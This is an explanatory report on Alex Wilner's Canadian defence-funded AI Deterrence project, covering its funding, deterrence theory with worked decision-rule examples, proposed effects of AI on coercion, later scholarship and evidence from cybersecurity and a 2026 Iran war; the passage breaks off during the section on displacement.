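# Alex Wilner's AI Deterrence Project for Canada's Department of National Defence

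## What was the AI Deterrence project, and why did Canada fund it?

AI Deterrence was a research project on how artificial intelligence might change the use of threats in international security. Alex Wilner, a political scientist at Carleton University in Ottawa, led it between 2018 and 2021. Canada's Department of National Defence (DND) paid for it through Innovation for Defence Excellence and Security (IDEaS), a program that funds research by universities, companies and individuals outside government. The project dealt mainly with machine learning, in which software learns patterns from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Its few published results are theory that Wilner set out in 2019 and 2020, and interviews with security experts that he and two colleagues reported in 2021.

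Wilner studied how to deter terrorism and cyberattacks before he turned to AI. His Carleton University profile, *Alex S. Wilner*, lists a co-edited volume, *Deterring Terrorism* (2012), his own book, *Deterring Rational Fanatics* (2015), and a federal grant for work on cyber deterrence in 2016 and 2017. Research in both fields applies a theory designed for nuclear-armed states to opponents who are harder to identify and threaten.

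### Deterrence and the challenger's decision

Deterrence means using threats to persuade an adversary not to do something. Compellence, a word the economist Thomas Schelling coined in the 1960s, means using threats to persuade an adversary to do something it would otherwise avoid. A government practises deterrence when it warns its neighbour not to send troops across the border. If the troops have already crossed, the government practises compellence when it threatens sanctions unless they leave. Coercion includes both deterrence and compellence.

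Theorists usually expect compellence to be harder than deterrence, because a compelled government has to back down in public, whereas a deterred one can say it never meant to attack. This also makes successful deterrence hard for researchers to identify, since no attack occurs whether the adversary was deterred or never planned one.

The side that issues the threat is usually called the defender, and the side that decides whether to heed it is the challenger. Deterrence by punishment threatens retaliation after the act. Deterrence by denial convinces the challenger that its action will not bring the expected gain, as when a bank advertises that its tellers cannot open the vault. Deterrence by delegitimization attacks the beliefs, reputation or justification on which the action depends. For example, a militant group that recruits on religious grounds could lose support if respected clerics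 declare its bombings sinful, even when its members do not fear death and hold no territory that a government could strike.

Deterrence by denial aims to persuade a challenger that an attack isn't worth trying, whereas plain defence stops the attack whatever the challenger decides. If an intruder tries to break into a military network and the firewall blocks every attempt, the defender has defeated him but has not deterred him, because he still chose to attack. Deterrence by denial happens when another intruder looks at the same firewall, reckons that the effort would be wasted and leaves the network alone. In practice one system often does both jobs, but the distinction matters for AI because a better detector might stop many attackers without discouraging any of them from trying.

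A simple rule puts the challenger's decision into numbers. Let *p* be the chance of capture, as the challenger perceives it. A challenger who escapes keeps the gain; one who does not escape gets nothing and pays the penalty. If staying at home is worth zero, the challenger attacks when

(1 − *p*) × gain > *p* × penalty.

The attack looks worthwhile as long as *p* is below gain ÷ (gain + penalty). Suppose a smuggler expects to make 10 from a successful trip and lose 40 if the coast guard catches him. He breaks even when the chance of capture is 10 ÷ 50, or 20 percent. He goes if the chance is 10 percent, since his expected gain of 9 is more than his expected penalty of 4, but stays home if it rises to 25 percent, which makes the expected gain 7.5 and the expected penalty 10.

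The defender can change the smuggler's decision by raising either the penalty or *p*, the chance of capture. If the chance of capture is 10 percent and the penalty doubles from 40 to 80, the smuggler still goes, because his expected gain is 9 and his expected penalty is 8. If the penalty stays at 40 and the chance of capture doubles to 20 percent, both are 8 and he breaks even. Doubling the chance of capture deters slightly more here because it reduces the expected gain as well as increasing the expected penalty.

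In this rule, *p* is a belief. If the coast guard secretly installs a system that doubles its actual rate of interceptions, the smuggler's calculation doesn't change until he hears about the system or loses enough boats to suspect one. The "penalty" has to include whatever the challenger loses when an attempt fails, such as money or a method that the defender now recognises. Without some loss of that kind, even a very small chance of success would justify trying, and denial could not deter anyone.

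The rule is crude because it assumes a challenger who weighs the odds calmly and loses nothing by waiting. A government that believes its position is getting worse every year may attack at odds that would not justify an attack under the rule.

Deterrence works only if several conditions are met. The challenger must have a real choice and know which act the defender wants to prevent. It must also believe that the defender is able and willing to respond, and conclude that holding back is the better option. Most of this depends on signalling, which means communicating capability, intent and expectations to an adversary through words or actions. *Four Things to Consider on the Future of AI-enabled Deterrence* (Wilner, Babb and Davis, 2021) likewise starts from the premise that deterrence seldom happens by itself and that countries have to make their intentions and capabilities known.

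### Challenge 10

IDEaS was new when Wilner applied. The government had announced it in its defence policy, *Strong, Secure, Engaged*, and launched it in April 2018. *Defence finalizes 160 contracts for its Competitive Projects innovation program* (Mann, 2019) put the planned spending at C$1.6 billion over 20 years. The first call for proposals, the Department of National Defence's *Competitive Projects*, contained 16 "challenges", or problems the military wanted outsiders to solve. Most called for equipment or software, such as lighter body armour, navigation without GPS, and sensors to find submarines off the Canadian coast.

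Challenge 10, "Proactive Deterrence", was much looser, so a scholar without a prototype could reasonably apply. DND wanted tools, techniques and concepts for anticipating and deterring international crises and war. Its examples were a forecasting capability, ways of using game theory to assess emerging instability, and new strategies for defence diplomacy.

The call is also the best guide to DND's motives. In it, DND wrote that competition between major powers, threats from non-state groups, and trouble in space and cyberspace had brought deterrence back to the centre of defence thinking. The existing theory dated largely from the Cold War, when the main worry was nuclear war between two sides of similar strength. DND now saw many actors, each with a variety of tools, and domains such as cyberspace where it can be hard to establish who carried out an attack. In terms of the decision rule,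 a defender who cannot identify the attacker has trouble imposing any penalty.

Canada relies on NATO and NORAD, its joint air-defence command with the United States, for most of its deterrence. The Department of National Defence presented the research as part of Canada's contribution to that collective effort. The department also encouraged applicants to draw on ideas from outside defence, since companies, political bodies and terrorist groups all try to influence behaviour through the consequences people expect. This suited Wilner, who had spent years applying deterrence theory to terrorists.

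In Challenge 10, the department asked for fresh thinking about deterrence in general. The challenge refers to "enabling technologies" and data analytics but does not mention artificial intelligence, although AI was among the fields that IDEaS as a whole meant to support. Wilner chose to focus on AI in his response. The award is therefore weak evidence that Canadian defence planners already saw AI as a deterrence problem in 2018, and rather better evidence that they thought their ideas about deterrence were out of date.

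### The two awards

The program funded projects in stages. Component 1a offered up to C$200,000 for at most six months' work to establish whether an idea had merit. DND could stop a project halfway, after an interim report. It judged the final report on scientific or technical merit, novelty, impact, feasibility and cost. It could then invite successful teams to propose a second stage, Component 1b, worth up to C$1 million for at most a year. Only teams that had finished the first stage were eligible, and there was no open call.

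The Department of National Defence (2019) counted 634 proposals and 160 contracts in the first stage, a success rate of about one in four. A committee of experts inside DND reviewed the proposals before the federal procurement department awarded contracts, according to the Department of National Defence's *IDEaS awards its first innovation contracts to recruit, retain, and reach 25%* (2018). The rules allowed six contracts per challenge and up to four more if money became available. The maximum for the sixteen challenges was therefore 160 contracts, so if DND kept to the limit for each challenge, ten teams began work on Proactive Deterrence.

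Three of them appear in the Department of National Defence's list of second-stage awards, *IDEaS 1b Project Recipients*. "AI Deterrence: Science, Theory, and Practice" received C$214,582.26. The University of British Columbia received C$270,894 for "Concepts as Tools for Proactive Deterrence", and a project titled "BMU Deterrence Intelligent Room Platform" received C$970,864.10. DND cautions that the government's contract disclosures take precedence over the amounts on this list.

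The first of these awards is almost certainly Wilner's. Its title is nearly identical to that of a paper he published in 2019, and Carleton University credits him with "two major IDEaS grants (2018-2021)" for work on AI and deterrence.

Wilner's award was the smallest on a list of about 70, most of them above C$900,000. The next smallest was for the British Columbia study. Both titles suggest conceptual work, which needs salaries and travel but no laboratory or test hardware, so the low figures probably reflect the cost of such research more than DND's opinion of it. The second award implies that DND accepted Wilner's first report and judged that stage a success under its own criteria. That judgment covered some months of early work, done well before the interview findings were published.

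The size of the first award is less clear because the second-stage list does not cover it, but it was capped at C$200,000. Mann reported a total of C$26.8 million for the 160 first-stage contracts, an average of C$167,500. If Wilner's contract was close to that average, his two awards totaled roughly C$380,000. Under the cap, they cannot have exceeded about C$415,000. Defence Research and Development Canada, DND's science agency, is also on record as a funder of the project.

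### Aims, people and dates

Wilner described his aims in Carleton University's *New Research Explores AI's Implications for Defence, National Security and Intelligence*, a news story from early 2020. He said people had often argued about AI in warfare but understood little about its use in strategy or tactical decisions, and that the connection between AI and deterrence "has barely been explored". His working hypothesis was that AI "could improve the certainty and severity of a coercive message". Certainty and severity correspond to the chance of capture and the penalty, the two quantities a defender can raise in the decision rule. "We don't know yet," he told the university, "but it could help make better use of a threat." Part of the project was to find out whether some countries were already using AI in this way.

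By 2021 the team described the project's purpose more broadly, as understanding how AI intersects with traditional deterrence theory and practice in the physical and digital worlds. They had in mind applications ranging from organized crime and terrorism to cyberattacks and nuclear conflict. That range is very wide for a project of this size, which helps explain why the team relied on experts' judgment and did not try to measure deterrence in any one setting.

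The project team had four known members. Wilner taught at Carleton's Norman Paterson School of International Affairs, as an assistant professor in early 2020 and an associate professor by mid-2021. Casey Babb was a doctoral candidate at the same school. He was also a senior analyst in the National and Cyber Security Branch of Public Safety Canada, the federal department for domestic security, and an associate fellow of the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank in London. Jessica Davis was president of Insight Threat Intelligence and a former senior analyst at the Canadian Security Intelligence Service. Jennifer O'Rourke was a research assistant. Babb and Davis co-wrote the 2021 article and helped with its research. Both had experience in government security work, which was useful for a study that depended on talking to officials.

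The two stages could have lasted eighteen months at most under the terms of the original call, yet Wilner dates his grants across three years. Part of the explanation may be the gap between stages, since DND was still moving teams from the first call into Component 1b at the start of 2020. The main dates are these:

- **April to June 2018.** DND opened the first IDEaS call on 9 April and closed it on 7 June, according to SDQuébec, a defence-industry site.
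- **August 2018 to January 2019.** DND announced its first contracts in August and had completed all 160 by mid-January.
- **2019.** Wilner published his first paper on AI and deterrence.
- **January 2020.** More than 30 teams from the first call had signed contracts for the second stage, and many more were about to follow, as SDQuébec's *See what IDEaS has been up to!* (2020) reported.
- **February 2020.** Carleton University's *NPSIA professor studies artificial intelligence and defence* (2020) publicized the IDEaS grant on 21 February. Three days later Wilner opened a two-day conference on AI and defence, for which a separate DND program, Mobilizing Insights in Defence and Security (MINDS), paid.
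- **Later in 2020.** Wilner developed the theory further in a book chapter.
- **25 July 2021.** Wilner, Babb and Davis published what they had learned from dozens of interviews and consultations in Canada, the United States, the United Kingdom, Europe, Israel and elsewhere.

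## How did the project expect AI to change deterrence?

Wilner gave his first answer in January 2019 in *Artificial Intelligence and Deterrence*, a paper for a NATO symposium in London. He called it an exercise in speculation, and reasoned from AI's capabilities to how it might affect a threat. He considered only narrow AI, meaning software built for a specific task such as recognising faces, and called general AI science fiction.

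The paper proposed nine effects. "New Technologies and Deterrence" (Wilner and Babb 2020), a chapter in Osinga and Sweijs's edited volume *Deterrence in the 21st Century* (2021), covers all nine again and is the source of most of the examples below.

### Nine proposed effects

AI could strengthen denial by improving defences. Software can watch a network for tiny irregularities without getting tired, and it can direct an interceptor at an incoming missile faster than a person can. Some challengers will stop trying if they come to expect failure.

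Wilner thought drone swarms would favour attack over defence. A destroyer can easily stop one small drone, but software can coordinate thousands of cheap ones, more than the ship can shoot down. If the ship stops 95 percent of 1,000 drones, 50 still reach it. He thought swarms would also favour deterrence by punishment over deterrence by denial, because a state that has them can threaten retaliation its opponent cannot block.

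The effect on logistics is less dramatic but perhaps more dependable. A government that threatens to send a large force overseas has to move, supply and coordinate it, and its adversary knows how hard that is. Better planning software makes the threat easier to carry out and therefore more credible.

AI could help a defender act before a challenger does by comparing the challenger's past and current behaviour to estimate its next move. The defender could then issue a warning or reinforce the right border. Wilner and Babb call this "hyper-coercion". They suggest that a challenger might drop some plans if it believes the defender can always predict its moves. This would require the predictions to be accurate and the challenger to know that they are.

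Deepfakes, synthetic video or audio of real people, are a new way to attack a reputation. Wilner and Babb imagine Russia privately threatening an American candidate with a fabricated recording. The threat works if the candidate fears voters will believe the recording before anyone can disprove it. Wilner and Babb class this as deterrence by delegitimization, although the same recording would work equally well for compellence.

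AI's speed could give an advantage to whoever strikes first. When both sides use AI to find openings to attack, each side's software reacts to the other's, and an opening may close within moments. A commander who sees one has a reason to attack immediately, and knows that the enemy's commander does too.

Cheap AI could help weak actors, because companies develop most of the technology and sell it widely. A small state or an armed group can buy tools for cyberattacks or disinformation that it could not have built. But weak actors may lack the data to train a system, and governments could restrict sales of the AI they develop themselves.

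States with fewer ethical limits on AI could gain an advantage. A government that lets its machines choose targets without human approval can make threats that a government with stricter rules cannot match. Allies with different rules may also struggle to fight together. Wilner and Babb worried that Western engineers would refuse military work while Chinese companies cooperated. That prediction has held up poorly. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, record that OpenAI dropped its general ban on military uses in January 2024, though it still prohibited work on weapons, and that Google removed its pledge not to build AI for weapons in February 2025.

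### The jaywalkers of Jinan

Finally, Wilner expected AI surveillance to deter crime if the authorities announced that they were using it. His example was the Chinese city of Jinan, where cameras photograph jaywalkers and software matches their faces to identity photos. The authorities can then display an offender's details on a roadside screen and issue a fine. The police said that jaywalking fell by 90 percent, a figure Wilner and Babb repeat without mentioning its source.

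The case has one strength as evidence of deterrence, which is that cameras cannot physically stop anyone from crossing a road. If the cameras caused the decline, they must have done so by changing people's decisions.

However, the figure does not prove that the cameras were the cause. The police may also have sent more officers to those crossings, or installed the cameras at crossings that had just had an unusually bad month. Some pedestrians may have crossed further down the street instead. Ruling out these explanations would require counting jaywalkers at similar crossings without cameras and on nearby streets. Even if the cameras did reduce jaywalking, the fine and the embarrassment might have deterred people more than the AI did. Wilner and Babb acknowledge that it is hard to attribute the effect to the technology itself.

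They also suggest that announced surveillance might discourage terrorists, organised criminals and foreign spies. Jinan offers little support for this, as the decision rule shows. Suppose a jaywalker gains 1 by saving a minute and loses 19 through the fine and the shame if identified. He waits for the light once the chance of being identified passes 5 percent. A spy who would gain 60 from success and lose 40 from capture goes ahead unless the chance of capture is at least 60 percent, and will work much harder than the jaywalker to avoid recognition.

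The project's case study was the European Union's iBorderCtrl trial, in which a computer-generated figure questioned travellers at border crossings in Greece, Hungary and Latvia while software checked their faces for signs of deception. Wilner and Babb draw early lessons from the case study but report no measured change in who tried to cross.

### What the 2020 chapter added

Wilner and Babb considered only military threats between states and called their method "structured speculation". They gave far-reaching reasons why AI might make deterrence fail.

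Wilner and Babb write that AI may remove the fog of war, the uncertainty about what is happening in a conflict, because software can combine reports from many sources almost as they arrive and give leaders more information. But more information is not always stabilising. Drawing on workshops that the RAND Corporation held in 2017, they describe a state that believes its rival can find and destroy all its nuclear launchers. Even if the belief is wrong, the state may fire early to avoid losing them, or build many more.

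AI also makes a rival's military strength harder to assess. A government can count its rival's tanks, but it has trouble judging the quality of the rival's software, and the rival cannot prove that quality by handing over the code. If the chapter is right about both effects, AI would leave governments knowing more about where a rival's forces are but less about how well those forces would fight.

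The second claim is that AI may give political decisions a superficial rationality. A machine's recommendation looks coolly calculated, even though nobody may be able to explain how the machine reached it. Deterrence depends on understanding what a particular adversary wants and fears, and Wilner and Babb doubt that an opaque computation can replace that understanding. They add that two such systems could react to each other and start a "flash war", much as trading programs drove the stock market's "flash crash" in 2010. Their main example is a fictional two-hour war between the United States and China, which AI triggers and which ends in a nuclear exchange. The example illustrates how such a war could happen but is not evidence of how likely it is.

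Replacing soldiers with machines could make a government's threats more or less believable. Wilner and Babb argue that a government can more believably threaten missions that would kill soldiers if machines can carry them out instead. In a footnote, they cite the political scientist Erik Gartzke for the opposite view. He argues that sending soldiers shows a government cares enough to risk lives, while a government that sends only machines has less to lose, so its adversary may conclude that it is not very committed. The chapter does not resolve the disagreement.

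Their fourth claim is that AI may favour pre-emption, which means attacking because the other side seems about to attack. Suppose that the challenger in the decision rule expects to lose an amount *w* by waiting, because its rival may strike first. If *p* is now the chance that the attack fails, the challenger attacks as long as *p* is below

(gain + *w*) ÷ (gain + penalty).

If the smuggler's gain is 10 and the penalty is 40, a waiting cost of 15 raises the break-even point from 20 to 50 percent. AI could therefore make an attack more likely if it made waiting dangerous enough, even if the gain and the penalty stayed the same. This claim is the best founded of the four because it depends only on fear on both sides, not on any particular advance in the technology. It is unknown how large AI would make *w* in a real crisis.

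### Effects that pull against each other

Several of these predictions work against each other. Better interception strengthens denial, but swarms overwhelm interceptors. A swarm weakens denial when a challenger uses it to get through the defender's defences, but strengthens punishment when the defender owns it, because it makes retaliation more certain. A good forecast gives a government time to warn off its adversary, but machine speed takes away the time the adversary needs to hear the warning and back down.

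Wilner and Babb lean towards the view that AI favours attackers over defenders, but they do not settle the question. They rely mostly on other scholars who expect speed and precision to help the attacker. They also write that AI may deter by denial in some cases and favour punishment "under other conditions", but they don't specify the conditions. Almost any outcome could therefore fit the theory, which makes it hard to prove wrong. Testing it would require specifying in advance which weapon, pair of countries and kind of threat should produce which result.

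The two papers also place the subject differently within the history of deterrence research. Scholars often divide that history into waves, and Osinga and Sweijs summarise the usual scheme in their preface. The first wave responded to the atomic bomb after the Second World War. The second, in the late 1950s and 1960s, used game theory. In the third, which took off in the 1970s, researchers tested deterrence theory against historical cases and statistics and questioned whether leaders are as rational as the theory assumes. The fourth followed the end of the Cold War and dealt with "rogue" states and, after 2001, terrorists.

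In 2019 Wilner still wrote of a fourth wave, but the chapter concludes that a fifth is "now emerging" and that AI will help to shape it. The change came partly from the chapter's setting, a volume that Osinga and Sweijs had built around the question of whether a fifth wave had begun. Scholars disagree on what defines this wave. In the same volume, Stefan Soesanto and Max Smeets associate it with resilience and with combining tools across domains, while later writers stress new technology.

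Soesanto and Smeets consider research on cyber deterrence stuck between the first and second waves of deterrence research because it lacks large datasets and thorough case studies. Research on AI and deterrence was in much the same position in 2020. Whichever wave it is counted as, it had not yet been tested in anything like the way deterrence theory was in the 1970s.

### Later scholarship

In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (2025), Erica Lonergan, a political scientist at Columbia University, doubts that AI will have a uniform effect on deterrence. She compares AI to electricity more than to nuclear weapons because it is a general-purpose technology that other systems use. An intelligence tool, a drone and a cyber defence program each raise different problems.

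She agrees with Wilner and Babb that autonomy and speed can make a threat more credible, and that better information about an adversary can prevent misunderstandings. But she adds that the information will help only if the algorithms are reliable and the data largely free of bias. She also mentions that AI may help armies deceive each other and so add to the fog of war, an idea she takes from the analyst Edward Geist.

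Lonergan's most important addition is reassurance, which Wilner and Babb barely discuss. A threat works only if the adversary believes that complying will keep it safe. If machines control the response, or deliver it too fast for anyone to call it off, the adversary may doubt this. In the extended decision rule, that doubt raises *w*, the cost of waiting. Speed can therefore make restraint less attractive even as it makes punishment more certain. Lonergan based her analysis on the AI of late 2025, but this objection becomes stronger as systems get faster and more autonomous.

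Toni Erskine and Steven Miller, who both study international politics, look beyond the battlefield to the decision to go to war. They describe two ways AI could enter that decision. An automated defence system could start a war by responding to a cyberattack or a clash between drones, or software could advise leaders, who would still make the choice. Erskine and Miller call more direct use of AI in such decisions "imminent and inevitable" but concede that their proposal remains speculative. The proposal therefore offers an argument for Wilner's expectations but little new evidence that they have come true.

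Their main concern about AI advice is automation bias, the tendency to trust what a computer recommends. They think language models worsen this bias by seeming human, because leaders may mistake fluent text for considered judgment. Their view that these models only imitate reasoning is open to dispute, but the concern applies even if the models reason well, because leaders can still defer too readily to a model that someone has given bad information.

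Nuclear weapons are a partial exception to the pressure for speed. Governments have rejected automatic retaliation, although it could in principle strengthen deterrence by making a response more certain. The United States, Britain and France pledged in 2022 to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions, and the American and Chinese presidents agreed on the same principle in November 2024. These promises would be hard for outsiders to verify in a crisis, but they show that states can decline to use faster machines even when they see an advantage in doing so.

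The assumption about narrow AI is also outdated. Erskine and Miller describe agreements in late 2024 through which Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI made general-purpose models available for American defence work. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the US government was telling a federal court it had used Grok, the model from Elon Musk's AI company, to support strikes on Iran. In his 2019 paper, Wilner could treat border cameras, deepfakes and military planning as separate products. A government or an armed group can now get help with many such tasks from one model, so the effects he listed are likely to arrive together.

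### Finding software flaws and fixing them

Evidence from cyberspace partly tests the first of Wilner's effects, that better AI will strengthen denial. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that on one academic test, language models found under 20 percent of software flaws at the start of 2025 and over 85 percent in 2026. A defender who finds a flaw first can fix it before an attacker exploits it.

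Fixing software flaws has proved much slower than finding them. Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, gives security researchers access to its strongest models. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported that the project had produced 37,966 candidate flaws by 2 November. Anthropic's public ledger contained 5,276 that counted as real and distinct. Anthropic had reported 4,866 of these to the software's maintainers and was preparing to report another 193. Only 217, about 4 percent of the 5,276, were marked as fixed. These figures come from an analysis by the security company VulnCheck, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), which counted nearly 12,000 new findings and 15 new fixes since September.

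Human review is the bottleneck. By early October, Anthropic had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates. It then began letting maintainers sort through unverified reports themselves, which shifted the work to them without eliminating it. The maintainer of cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, examined 34 reports and found that 19 described no vulnerability.

These numbers probably understate the repairs. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that the ledger covers only open-source software, so it leaves out any flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fix in their own products. The danger from unfixed flaws may also be limited. Of the 442 published flaws that VulnCheck could credit to Anthropic, it knew of two that attackers had exploited.

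Deterrence by denial depends on making attacks harder, and a better detector does not do that by itself. Someone still has to check the finding, write the repair and install it. In the meantime, an attacker with a similar model can look for the same flaw. The Glasswing figures don't measure deterrence because they don't cover attackers who considered a target and gave up, or those who tried because they expected to find it unrepaired.

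### Speed in the Iran war

Wilner expected AI to shorten the time between gathering intelligence and acting on it. The 2026 war with Iran, the largest test so far of how AI affects the pace of an attack, fits this expectation. American forces used the Maven Smart System, a platform from the software company Palantir that combines intelligence and helps select targets. The United States and Israel began their campaign on 28 February and hit more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, according to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

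The AI-assisted strikes did not produce the intended political result. By July, the American commander had reportedly told Washington that his list of targets was mostly exhausted, but in late November Iran was still striking American forces in the region and tankers in the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. In the project's terms, AI helped deliver a severe punishment very quickly, but the punishment failed to compel Iran to stop fighting.

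That is still indirect evidence about deterrence, because it comes from after the fighting began. Nobody has established whether AI's speed made the United States more willing to attack, and one campaign cannot show whether Iran would have behaved differently under a slower bombardment.

The war's most disputed use of AI, a strike on a girls' elementary school in Minab, also happened on the opening day. O'Connor puts the dead at 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Chennamkulath (2026) explains in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* that the site had changed and the military's intelligence record was out of date. An unreleased Pentagon review reportedly also blamed reliance on Palantir's system and cuts to the staff who worked on preventing civilian harm (IBTimes UK, *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike*, 2026).

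How much the software was at fault is still unclear. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Both accounts may be correct, since an officer who lacks time or an up-to-date record can approve a recommendation without noticing that it is wrong.

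Minab is evidence against the hope that AI will simply reduce uncertainty in war, because fast processing spread an old mistake instead of exposing it. It also illustrates Lonergan's point about reassurance, since a government that fears mistaken strikes whatever it does has less reason to hold back. However, no published evidence shows that Iran or anyone else has changed its behaviour for that reason.

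## What did the project's interviews find?

Wilner and colleagues put the questions from the theory papers to people who had worked in intelligence, border security and defence research. They reported four findings in a short article for Lawfare, an American website on national security law and policy. A government has to signal its AI capabilities for them to deter anyone, but signalling may help adversaries evade them. AI usually contributes to deterrence as one part of a longer intelligence process. Adversaries who meet an AI-backed defence may adapt or go elsewhere. Ethics will influence how far each country uses the technology.

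### The disclosure problem

Darek Saunders of Frontex, the European Union's border and coast guard agency, told the team that no government department makes public how it detects things. A smuggler who loses a boat therefore can't tell whether AI, good intelligence or bad luck was responsible. Wilner had expected AI to make threats more certain, but on Saunders's account it could do so without any adversary noticing.

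Joe Burton of the New Zealand Institute for Security and Crime Science compared AI with nuclear weapons. He thought that deterrence worked in the Cold War because people knew what a nuclear explosion looked like, and that a government that couldn't demonstrate its AI would deter few people with it. Richard Pinch, a former adviser on mathematics research at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, said by contrast that publicity risks "educating the adversary" on what to watch for.

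To illustrate the dilemma, suppose that each of 100 smugglers gains 10 from a successful trip and loses 20 if the coast guard catches him. Under the decision rule, he goes if he thinks the chance of capture is below 10 ÷ 30, or one third. At first the chance is 20 percent, and the smugglers know it. The coast guard then installs AI that raises it to 50 percent.

| Situation | Actual chance of capture | Chance the smugglers perceive | Trips | Captures | Successful trips |
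|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 20% | 20% | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| AI, kept secret | 50% | 20% | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| AI, announced and believed | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AI, announced, and smugglers learn to evade it | 25% | 25% | 100 | 25 | 75 |

The secret system catches 30 more smugglers but deters none. Once smugglers hear about it and believe it, each expects a gain of 5 against a penalty of 10 and stays at home. If they also learn from the announcement how to avoid detection, the expected gain rises to 7.5, the expected penalty falls to 5, and they all set out again.

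With these numbers, the coast guard should announce the system if it thinks the smugglers have less than a two-in-three chance of learning to evade it. Secrecy lets 50 trips succeed, whereas an announcement lets 75 succeed if the smugglers learn to evade the system and none if they don't. The smugglers will make trips only if evasion cuts their chance of capture below one third. If it cut the chance only to 40 percent, they would still stay at home.

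Anthony Finkelstein, then the British government's chief scientific adviser for national security, recommended a compromise in which adversaries know that the systems exist but not how they work. Wilner and colleagues want research into an AI equivalent of an open nuclear or anti-satellite test, which would display a capability without revealing how it works. They don't describe such a test. Seeing a nuclear explosion doesn't help anyone survive one, but a convincing demonstration of a detector may reveal what it looks for.

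Some authorities do advertise their surveillance tools. The police in Jinan publicised their cameras, and EUobserver reported on a promotional video for REACTION, a Greek border project, in which a swarm of drones identifies and tracks people on its own. Saunders's "no one" was therefore too strong, at least for governments in general. But a promotional video reveals very little about the software, so it is close to what Finkelstein had in mind. It is unclear whether the video convinced any smugglers.

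### Older secrets and a rival's algorithms

The political scientists Brendan Green and Austin Long had already studied this trade-off in other military technology. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) describes a case that supports Pinch. In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines, but kept this secret for fear that the Soviets would make their submarines quieter. A spy ring revealed the secret, the Soviets responded, and the Americans needed years to recover part of the advantage they had lost.

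An adversary may not believe a country that announces a capability but hides all the evidence for it. Green and Long suggest showing what the capability does while disguising how it works. They think the United States did this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, when it let the Soviets learn that the technology worked but fed them false information about how. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system to counter stealth aircraft. This is decent evidence that partial disclosure can protect a technology for a while. It is much weaker evidence of deterrence, and Green and Long say only that the disclosure may have helped.

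Green and Long (2020) conclude in *Conceal or Reveal?* that states are more likely to signal a secret capability if they could duplicate it and if the adversary might struggle to counter it. An AI system may meet one condition but not the other. An agency that can quickly retrain or replace a detection model loses less when an adversary learns about it, but if a simple trick with a mobile phone defeats the model, the agency has a good reason to keep it secret. The interviewees talked about AI as a single kind of capability, whereas Green and Long's conditions suggest deciding separately for each system whether to reveal it.

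Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, objects that concealing and revealing were never strict alternatives, because a navy can convince others that it can hit ships at a certain range and still keep the missile's technical data secret. He adds that secrecy can prevent crews from ever practising with a weapon under realistic conditions, so they may use it badly. The interviewees did not mention this practical drawback.

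CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* is about how people respond to a rival's AI, rather than what the owner of a capability should do. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, ran two crisis games in 2023 with 29 players who each had at least ten years' experience in national security. They played Green State, whose ally was in a territorial dispute with Purple State. Green and Purple both had nuclear weapons. The organisers divided the players at random into two groups and gave them identical briefings except for the intelligence on Purple's AI. One group knew how capable the AI was, while the other knew that Purple had AI but not how its leaders used it.

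Purple's moves followed a script that made the crisis worse in each of three rounds. In the first, players who knew about Purple's AI did not differ significantly from those who didn't in how much pressure they applied overall or in their mix of diplomatic, economic and military measures. But the informed players chose the mildest type of signal ten times, against four times for the uninformed players. The uninformed players favoured medium-strength moves meant to test what Purple could do, which made up 60 percent of their choices, compared with 36 percent for the informed players.

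By the third round, Purple had struck Green's satellites, radars and airfields. The uninformed group now hit back harder than the informed one, a statistically significant difference, though still without nuclear weapons. The uninformed players said they wanted to make up for what they didn't know with a stronger conventional response.

This complicates Finkelstein's compromise. A rival who knows that an AI system exists but not how it works is roughly in the position of the uninformed group. Hiding the details might protect the system but also make a war more violent once it has begun. Border agencies can worry less about this, because smugglers usually can't respond to uncertainty with a military attack.

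The result is tentative because members of each group talked to one another, so their choices weren't independent, and because only one of CSIS's several comparisons clearly stood out. With so few players, the lack of a difference in the other comparisons is also poor evidence that AI makes no difference. CSIS calls for more players, including more from outside the United States, and more levels of AI capability.

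### AI in a longer investigation

Dave Palmer, who had worked for GCHQ and the domestic security service MI5, doubted that AI would deter criminals on the spot at a border, or that there would be a single moment when the technology worked and officers caught someone. He expected it to help border agencies notice unlawful behaviour and pass the information to other organisations, which could use it in a broader effort against the people responsible.

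Software might, for example, flag a haulage company whose journeys make no commercial sense. Months later, the police arrest the organiser and seize his money, and some other smugglers give up when they hear about the arrest. AI has then contributed to deterrence, even though those smugglers have never heard of the software. This gets around the disclosure problem, because the smugglers only need to know about the arrest. It also makes it almost impossible to work out how much AI contributed, because informants, accountants and detectives all contributed to the same arrest.

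Palmer was too pessimistic about catching people on the spot. Inkstick describes a Greek police report from 2022 in which an automated surveillance system detected twelve migrants about to cross the Evros River from Turkey. The system alerted a police unit, which apprehended them when they landed, and prosecutors later charged three of them as smugglers. The case doesn't refute his doubt about deterrence, however, because the system was already monitoring the twelve when they got into the boat.

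### Smugglers with misleading phones

Displacement happens when a challenger shifts to another target, method or domain because the first has become harder. Wilner and colleagues imagine a state that abandons naval operations when faced with better AI and turns to cyberattacks. They also expect adversaries to build their own AI and to tamper with the data that a defender's systems depend on.

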